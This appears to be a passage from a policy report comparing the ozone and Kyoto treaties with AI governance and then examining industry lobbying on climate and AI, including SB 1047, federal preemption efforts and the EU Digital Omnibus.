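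The explanation has a mixed record. In the 1994 study it predicted most countries' positions on ozone, but on acid rain it predicted only the pushers well. It classed the United States, the most important country on ozone, as an intermediate, although the Americans ended up leading the negotiations. Ian Rowlands tested it on climate policy in 1995, and 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. He allowed for three kinds of behaviour, so random guessing would have been right for about eight. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer it only as a first approximation.

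### Ozone: from a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made refrigerators safer because, unlike the fluids used earlier, they did not burn or poison people. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, air conditioners and insulating foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

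This was still a hypothesis, but in response Americans quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate substances that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, a much lower standard than proof. A year later the agency banned CFCs in most aerosols. The ban mattered because the United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use. It cost little because other propellants were available.

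European governments considered the same science too speculative to justify a ban. CFC exports earned Britain a lot of foreign currency, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers, had great influence on the British government.

Assessments can also reduce the pressure to act. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but its reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered this to between 2% and 4%. In 1982 members of the American delegation said that they would not have banned CFCs in aerosols if they had known this in 1977. In 1983 the United States still asked other countries to adopt the same ban, but this would have cost Americans almost nothing because they already had one.

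In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and scientists did not yet agree that CFCs were responsible. In 1986 a detailed assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses.

President Reagan's budget office was sceptical of deep cuts in CFC use, but the EPA wanted them. A cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers settled the matter. It found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The EPA estimated that a treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion for $21 billion in costs. It expected more than five million Americans to die by 2165 of skin cancer caused by ozone loss if there were no controls, and about 200,000 if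 CFC use were halved.

The EPA estimated that the treaty's benefits would be 170 times its costs, so the treaty would have been worth signing even if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold. That margin matters because projections that run to 2165 are easy to criticise, and the EPA had an interest in making the treaty look good.

The EPA also found that the benefits to the United States would exceed the costs even if it made the same cuts alone. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which all countries gain if everyone makes cuts but each gains more by leaving the cuts to others. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. The EPA expected that if the country acted alone, other countries' CFC use would grow and half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100, almost the same loss as with no controls at all. With a treaty, the loss would be about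 1%.

At Montreal in September 1987, the Americans proposed a 95% cut in CFCs and the Europeans proposed a freeze. Governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. Strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone over Antarctica came only after they had signed.

### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of world capacity. In 1975 it promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it also fought restrictions for a decade. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont's scientists had found several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive. No customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal, so when the political pressure eased in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped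 funding research on substitutes.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence, using models similar to those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report. They concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone. In September the company publicly supported international limits, saying it was following the science.

Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered at least as much. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Buyers were unlikely to resist, since the coolant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont lacked only a market for substitutes, which an international limit on CFCs would create. The company also feared that Congress or the EPA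 would impose stricter rules on American producers alone.

In March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. A company official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week. This may well be true, but managers had by then been planning the switch away from CFCs for almost two years.

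The profit motive explains why DuPont stopped opposing limits, but it took the science and the public alarm about the ozone hole to make governments consider limits at all. Not everything went as DuPont had planned. Electronics companies, which had used a profitable kind of CFC for cleaning, switched to water-based methods instead of buying a substitute, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs.

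### A treaty with assessments built in

The 50% cut was not enough. EPA officials had said it would take an immediate 85% cut just to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. But the Montreal Protocol included a way to correct such mistakes. It requires governments to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, with the help of expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification.

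Governments used the first review of the Montreal Protocol, in 1990, to agree to end CFC production by 2000. Britain, which had led the resistance, now supported a phase-out, and Imperial Chemical Industries had discovered that it could sell substitutes too.

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) attributes much of the later progress to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Its members know the affected industries well, and many work in them or regulate them. They report which uses of a chemical have a workable alternative, and governments can then ban those uses. Companies that expect such bans have a reason to invent the next alternative. In 2007 governments used a detailed study of refrigeration, foams, medical sprays and fire protection to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs.

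The panel therefore assesses both the harm and the cost of restraint, and its work can reduce that cost. AI has no equivalent, because the UN Panel presents its findings to a meeting that holds no negotiations, and no AI treaty has numerical limits that an assessment could help tighten.

Governments also made it less expensive for reluctant countries to join the ozone treaty and more expensive to stay out. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of its CFCs. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and later a fund, initially of $400 million. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

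### Why Kyoto turned out differently

The IPCC, the scientific organisation for climate change, was at least comparable to the one for ozone. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol then required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012, with a 7% cut for the United States. Months before the agreement, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries from limits. President Clinton's administration signed anyway but never asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

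Sunstein explains the difference by comparing what each treaty offered the United States. His ozone figures, in 1985 dollars, come from the EPA. His climate figures, in 1990 dollars, come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Billions of dollars, for the United States | Montreal, with other countries | Montreal cuts, acting alone | Kyoto, with other countries | Kyoto cuts, acting alone |
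|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | about 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Cutting greenhouse gases costs more than cutting CFCs because almost everything that burns fuel contributes to climate change, while a handful of companies made most CFCs. The benefits are lower partly because the Kyoto Protocol would have done so little. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100, since it exempted China and India and required only modest cuts from other countries. Economists also expected most of the damage from climate change to come later and in poorer countries. Some countries benefit from gradual warming, whereas ozone loss harms them all.

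The climate figures are much less reliable than the table suggests. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate of the cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. An industry-funded study had estimated the cost at $2,700 a year per household, while the Clinton administration expected energy bills to rise by about $100. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change.

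The timing is also a problem, because the Senate voted in 1997 and Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense that costs were high and benefits low, not that they had seen such numbers. That seems plausible, although industry campaigns against climate science helped to form that sense.

The best evidence for his view is that the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate, while Britain did the reverse. Several of Kyoto's supporters had also accepted targets that required very little. Germany's target was an 8% cut from its 1990 emissions, but by 1997 they had already fallen 10% because East German industry had collapsed. Russia's emissions had fallen by 30%, but it was allowed to emit as much as in 1990, so it could sell its spare permits. Canada had to make a real cut, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target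 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*), and its government had given up on reaching it.

Barrett puts more of the blame on Kyoto's design. A climate treaty has to get countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, all at once, and Kyoto did none of these. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it had no trade restrictions. A country that missed its target was supposed to cut more in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing to join that period or by demanding an easier target.

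Better treaty design would probably have helped with Canada. It is less clear how it would have helped with the United States, because a threat would have had to outweigh a perceived loss of some $300 billion, and few countries could credibly make one that large. Barrett acknowledges that ozone was a much easier problem than climate. With only two treaties to compare, nobody can say exactly how much of the difference in outcomes was due to design and how much to costs.

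Kyoto could also have benefited the world while being a bad bargain for the United States. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, Barrett (1998) calculated that the overall benefits of the cuts would exceed their costs if countries made them in the cheapest way. Nordhaus and Boyer's figures imply a net loss for the world too. But even if Barrett was right about the world as a whole, the Senate was voting on behalf of Americans.

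### Experts who change what governments want

An account based on interests has to explain how governments learn what their interests are. Nobody can see the ozone layer, and a minister does not know how exposed the country is until somebody works it out. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, argues that governments facing such technical uncertainty turn to epistemic communities, his term for networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Officials ask these experts for advice, some of the experts get posts in ministries and international organisations, and their view of the problem gradually becomes the official one.

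Haas applied this to ozone in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He found that an international community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies.

Between 1982 and 1986 American officials went from regretting the aerosol ban to considering much deeper cuts, because of what scientists told them about how much ozone the country might lose. Even DuPont's change of position began with a review by its own atmospheric experts. Costs and exposure alone do not explain the officials' shift, since Americans had not become more likely to get skin cancer from a given loss of ozone.

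The expert account does not explain Britain's position well. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, yet their government continued to oppose deep cuts. The account also doesn't explain the climate case well, where many more experts had less effect on American policy. Haas accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, which concedes a good deal to the rival account.

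The definition of an expert is also a problem. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Molina and Rowland alongside two senior State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Benedick was the chief American negotiator. If the community includes the negotiators, it influenced the American position almost by definition.

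The interest-based account does little to explain why leaders sometimes act despite the apparent costs. Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts on the climate policies of five rich countries and found that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for emissions cuts regardless of the evidence on harm or cost. It is also easy to decide afterwards that whatever a government did must have been in its interest.

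The two accounts explain more together than separately. The EPA needed atmospheric models to estimate how many cancers a treaty would prevent, so it relied on experts to estimate the benefits. But how much their findings could change the decision depended on the costs. On the figures in the table, scientists would have had to persuade Americans that Kyoto was worth 27 times as much as Nordhaus and Boyer thought before it broke even. An assessment that doubled or tripled the expected benefit would not have changed the result.

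### Where the main AI states fit

The placements below are judgements, because nobody has calculated exposure or the cost of restraint for AI as the EPA did for ozone. Restraint here means a binding limit on developing or releasing frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

| Country or group | Exposure | Cost of restraint | Judgement | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High: its economy runs on networks that AI could attack | Very high: it has most of the computing power and the leading companies | Intermediate, but acts like a dragger in international talks | Its leaders may not believe the exposure is high |
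| China | High, for similar reasons | High: it is the second-largest developer | Intermediate | Nobody has tested its support for international rules with a limit on Chinese companies |
| European Union | High | Lower: it has few frontier developers | Pusher | It has delayed parts of its AI Act, so it may see the costs as higher |
| Britain | High | Medium: Google DeepMind is based in London | Between pusher and intermediate | It has led on evidence, which is cheaper than limits |
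| Most countries without large AI companies | Uncertain | Low now, but higher if they expect AI to make them richer | Bystanders, with exceptions such as Barbados | Many care more about getting access to AI |

With ozone, the country that had used the most CFCs could give them up cheaply, and it became the main advocate of restricting them. With AI, the two countries that could do most to reduce the danger also have the most to lose by acting, even without counting the advantage each hopes to gain over the other. The EU is in an easier position because most of the companies it would restrain are foreign. Britain and Germany were also in an easier position at Kyoto.

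A country's type also depends on what others ask it to do. Reporting an incident takes a company a few days of staff time and causes some embarrassment, while a ban on training larger models could cost it most of its expected profits. The United States could therefore be a pusher on reporting and a dragger on limits. It did something similar in 1983, when it pressed other countries to adopt the aerosol ban it had already paid for. An AI negotiation might make more progress if it began with measures that the American and Chinese governments already require or that their companies already take.

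### Where the comparison fails

People who want an international body for AI often look to these precedents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an expert commission and named both the IPCC and the ozone treaty's scientific panel as comparable institutions. CFCs offered states no large geopolitical benefits, but the paper warned that developing AI does, and that states might therefore not regulate it adequately.

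The private benefits of AI are also much larger than those of CFCs, and harder to separate from the danger. Another coolant could replace CFCs because people only wanted their refrigerators to stay cold. With AI, customers often want the dangerous ability itself. A model that finds security flaws for the people who repair them can find the same flaws for attackers, and a developer that removes the ability takes it from both. The companies and their customers would notice this loss immediately, but the people whom a limit saved from an attack would never know it had protected them.

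There is also much less agreement about the harm from AI, especially about loss of human control, than there was about the harm from ozone loss. The EPA could multiply an expected loss of ozone by a known effect on skin cancer. A government considering a limit on AI would have company figures for the costs but very little evidence for estimating the benefits. It might then count the benefits as zero, which would make the costs of any limit appear to exceed its benefits, as they did with Kyoto.

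Most countries would also gain little by acting alone. Ho and colleagues point out that people can use AI systems from other countries and that accidents can spread across borders, so a country's own rules may not protect it from models built elsewhere. The United States is again an exception for now, because it has most of the computing power and its own rules would cover much of the problem. How long this lasts depends on how quickly developers elsewhere catch up, much as the benefit of cutting CFCs alone would have faded as other countries used more of them.

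Finally, AI has no substitute product. Developers can restrict who uses a model or sell one that does fewer things, but customers give something up in either case. A real substitute would be about as capable, and people could reliably control it. In July 2026 the UN Panel found that no reliable method exists for controlling highly autonomous systems.

This gap may close. CFC substitutes were not commercially viable in 1980 either, and DuPont had shelved its research because it expected no regulation that would make customers pay for them. If AI developers expected credible limits on systems that cannot be controlled, they might likewise find it worth spending more on control. But DuPont's chemists already had a list of candidate molecules, while AI developers do not yet know whether a way to control such systems is possible.

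## Industry lobbying

Lobbying here means any attempt by companies or their trade groups to influence what a government decides. It includes giving officials estimates of what a rule would cost, which governments often get from the companies the rule would bind. Industry funded one of the best-known estimates of what the Kyoto Protocol would cost Americans, and a technology trade group produced a $600 billion estimate in the debate over state AI laws. Lobbying is legal, and it gives officials information they could not easily get otherwise. But companies may also use it to persuade a government to ignore an assessment, or to do nothing about findings it accepts.

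### Five channels of influence

The most familiar form of lobbying is direct contact, in which a company's staff or hired lobbyists meet legislators and officials, write to them and sometimes give them draft wording. Companies can also spend money on elections, which helps candidates who support them and makes other politicians wary of opposing them. They can fund research and think tanks, whose experts then give evidence that looks independent and sometimes is. They can attack an assessment or the people who wrote it, and their executives can take seats at official meetings.

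Disclosure rules cover these channels unevenly. American companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government, and the EU keeps a register with yearly estimates. Super PACs are American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They must name their donors, but a nonprofit that gives to them can often keep its own donors secret. Nobody has to report the cost of a campaign against a scientist, so the published figures are a minimum.

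### The attack on Benjamin Santer

Tobacco companies developed the method of attacking the science. In a 1969 memo, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". The companies only had to keep the safety of cigarettes in question, not prove it. Casper and colleagues call the general method the "Deny and Delay Playbook".

The Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed in 1989, used the method against the IPCC. At a meeting in November 1995, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's second report on climate science, including the sentence "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Chapter 8, on detecting climate change and identifying its causes, supported that sentence. Benjamin Santer, an atmospheric scientist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led the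 team that wrote the chapter. After the meeting he revised it to address late comments from governments and other reviewers and to make it consistent with the summary.

In May 1996 the coalition sent journalists and members of Congress a paper comparing the new chapter with an earlier draft. The coalition accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", at a time when the war in Bosnia had made "ethnic cleansing" a familiar phrase. In June Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz was not a climate scientist. He had helped the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research.

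Santer did remove several sentences that stressed how uncertain the evidence was, along with a concluding summary. He explained that no other chapter had a summary at both the beginning and the end, and that the revised text still discussed the uncertainties at length. He and 40 other scientists replied to Seitz in the same newspaper two weeks later, and the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, and two colleagues also wrote in. They said that IPCC rules required authors to respond to review comments, that the authors had made the changes for scientific reasons, and that no government had interfered. The American Meteorological Society published an open letter supporting Santer. In 1999, the IPCC revised its procedures and added review editors, who check that authors have dealt properly with comments.

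In a draft paper from December 1995, which came out years later in a lawsuit, the coalition's own technical advisers wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". They also found the arguments of the best-known sceptics unconvincing, but the coalition dropped that part from the version it distributed.

Governments accepted the report despite the attack. In July 1996, a month after Seitz's article, the United States endorsed it at a climate conference in Geneva and supported binding emissions limits for the first time. But the attack took up much of Santer's time and gave opponents in Congress a story about corrupt scientists. The IPCC could answer the accusation partly because it had rules to cite and a record of the comments. The UN Panel on AI has not published its method for settling disagreements, so it would find a similar accusation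 harder to answer.

### The memo about Robert Watson

Companies can also try to have the head of an assessment replaced. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after President George W. Bush took office, ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed the White House a memo that included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who had led NASA's ozone assessments, chaired the IPCC at the time. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, got the memo through a freedom of information request and published it in April 2002.

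That month the United States supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, to replace Watson, and IPCC member governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to 49. The memo is good evidence that ExxonMobil wanted Watson removed, but weaker evidence of why 76 governments voted for Pachauri. The election came fourteen months after the memo, and the United States had only one vote. India also campaigned for its own candidate, and many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world.

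Replacing the chair did not produce a gentler report either. The IPCC's 2007 report, produced under Pachauri, called the warming of the climate "unequivocal". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that had received more than $1.6 million from ExxonMobil, had already offered scientists and economists $10,000 each for essays on the report's weaknesses. The institute said it wanted independent scrutiny, but its letter to the scientists made it fairly clear that it expected criticism.

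### What climate lobbying cost

In *The climate lobby* (2018), Robert Brulle, a sociologist then at Drexel University, added up the disclosed spending on lobbying Congress about climate change. It came to more than $2 billion between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all reported lobbying spending. Electricity, fossil fuel and transport companies outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by about ten to one. Spending peaked around 2009, when Congress was considering a bill to cap emissions.

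Brulle's total includes companies on both sides, and some electricity companies supported the 2009 bill. It also covers only direct contact, so it leaves out advertisements, think tanks and campaigns like the one Santer faced.

No comparable industry campaign against either AI assessment is publicly known. One reason may be that AI companies review drafts of the International AI Safety Report and publish some of its most alarming evidence themselves. Another may be that the assessments don't yet threaten anyone's profits. Governments used the IPCC's 1995 report in negotiating binding limits on emissions, but no AI negotiation depends on the UN Panel's findings, so a company that wants to avoid a rule on AI does better to spend its money lobbying legislators.

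### AI lobbying in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. That was 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

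Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million and Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, roughly $6.5 million and $5 million. These figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report.

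Technology lobbying is approaching the scale of climate lobbying. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026). That rate would come to $80 million a year, while Brulle's total for climate lobbying averages about $120 million a year before adjusting for inflation. But the technology companies also lobby about children's safety, competition law and taxes, and nobody has separated out the share for AI.

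The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million two years earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, calculated this in October 2025 from the EU's lobbying register. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. The figures cover all digital policy, not only AI, and the spending totals are based on companies' own estimates.

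### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future, one of two rival networks that supply the industry's election money, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

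*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a network that wants stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to the network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge adds that Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections.

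AI developers, investors and executives had given more than $180 million to political networks by September 2026, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws. The networks' super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. That count excludes state elections, which matter because states have written most American AI laws. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) lists Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas as the main targets for spending on state elections.

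The largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

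The industry's record of wins overstates its success. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries by summer, but a committee can get a score like that by supporting people who were going to win anyway. Close general elections in November were a better test. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side with AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The two industries' committees spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These totals combine the two industries, so they do not show how AI money did by itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

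Most of the advertisements did not discuss AI, according to the Arizona Capitol Times, so voters who saw one could not easily tell that the race had anything to do with it. The candidates could tell, and a legislator who watched what happened to Bores may avoid writing a bill like the RAISE Act, an effect that would not show up in election results.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. In August 2024, OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could slow innovation and drive companies out of the state.

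Anthropic first asked for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Legislators made several of them. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it.

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting. His objections differed partly from those of the companies. Some companies wanted no state rules for models at all, while Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

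In his veto message, Newsom asked for a policy based on science. He mentioned the work of the US AI Safety Institute but did not cite the interim International AI Safety Report, which had been out for four months. Bengio had publicly supported the bill in a personal capacity, so Newsom was presumably aware of his views.

Lobbying may well have influenced Newsom's veto. Companies had failed to persuade most legislators, but after the vote they needed to persuade only him. He also had his own reasons to be careful. His veto message noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he would have known that they paid taxes there. A year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding bill.

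### The attempts to bar state AI laws

Many companies prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules, and they prefer that the federal rule be weak. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield AI companies from state laws in exchange for their voluntary cooperation. Barring states from making or enforcing their own rules in this way is called preemption.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to The Markup (2025), 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had counted at least 200 laws that the ban would have blocked, including ones on deepfakes and self-driving cars. Not every AI company wanted the ban, and Anthropic's chief executive,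 Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban "far too blunt".

A few Republicans joined a united Democratic caucus in opposing the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again almost immediately. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, Senator Ted Cruz included preemption in a policy plan in September, alongside a bill that would let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies identified as obstacles.

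The $600 billion figure appeared during the next attempt, when the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, calculated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government that much by 2035 (S&P Global, 2025). The US Chamber of Commerce also supported a pause. Supporters hoped to put it into the yearly defence bill, but the text released in December 2025 did not contain it, according to StateScoop.

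President Trump then issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws in court and to use federal funding to pressure states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can do so and has contested every such move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to enact preemption by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer.

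Supporters of overriding state AI laws have offered more in return after each failed attempt. The 2025 ban would have replaced the state laws with almost nothing. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a federal framework that would override state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group still thought it did too little about advanced AI. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that no attempt would succeed without support from both parties.

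By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, both still combined with preemption (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block models would conflict with the light regulation that Leading the Future wants alongside preemption. Companies have kept preemption on the agenda for a year and a half, but they have not controlled what lawmakers want in exchange for it.

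Scientific assessments have played little visible part in this debate. Supporters mostly point to the cost of complying with many different laws and to competition with China, while opponents point to states' rights and the harm those laws prevent. The 2025 ban and the executive order cite neither the International AI Safety Report nor any other scientific assessment. An assessor could have pointed out that states were then making most of the American rules that produce evidence about AI risks.

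### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to decide who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause on the high-risk duties and the rules on general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson answered that there would be no pause or grace period.

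In November the Commission proposed a delay after all, in its Digital Omnibus package of changes. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final law delays the high-risk duties by 16 months. Transparency rules still took effect in August 2026. The companies got two thirds of the delay they had asked for on high-risk systems, but no general pause for the rules on general-purpose models.

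The change between July and November suggests that companies had influence, but they were not the only ones asking. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June, and so did Mario Draghi in September. Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had in a 2024 report blamed regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. The American government was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. In addition, European standards organisations had missed their deadlines for technical standards on how to comply, and several member states were late in appointing regulators.

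The missing standards justified some delay, since companies couldn't follow standards that didn't yet exist, but they don't show that 16 months was the right length. The Commission based its case on late standards and compliance costs, and the international assessments had no visible role in it. Those assessments would not have settled the matter, because the second Safety Report is mainly about the most capable models, and the EU kept its obligations for those models. The delay affects people whom a hiring or credit system treats unfairly, a subject the report mostly leaves out.

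### Executives at official meetings

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, leaders had a working lunch with technology executives. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce, a step that Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The leaders and executives discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. The leaders then adopted nine declarations, including commitments on child safety. In May, officials had updated the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme under which AI developers report how they manage risks, but the leaders' texts did not mention it.

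There is no evidence that the lunch led to that omission. Leaders leave things out of summit texts for many reasons, and several of the companies already take part in the scheme.

A more permanent arrangement followed on 2 July, the day after the UN Panel published its first report. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government from countries such as Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and other companies. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue ended.

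The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. It makes sense to include companies in that work because they own much of the equipment and money it needs. But including them also gives executives regular meetings with leaders whose countries will buy AI systems and may want to regulate them. The UN Panel's scientists meet governments too, mostly through diplomats, but they have promised not to recommend anything, while executives are free to do so.

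### How much lobbying explains

The theory of regulatory capture is the strongest version of the claim that lobbying explains inaction. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make capture more likely: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources in few hands.

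*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, examines regulatory capture in American AI policy through interviews with 17 policy experts. The experts mostly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider, as a channel. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, and ten named the capture of academic research. The interviews took place before most of the spending of 2025 and 2026, and the experts described what they had seen or suspected, so the study is better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

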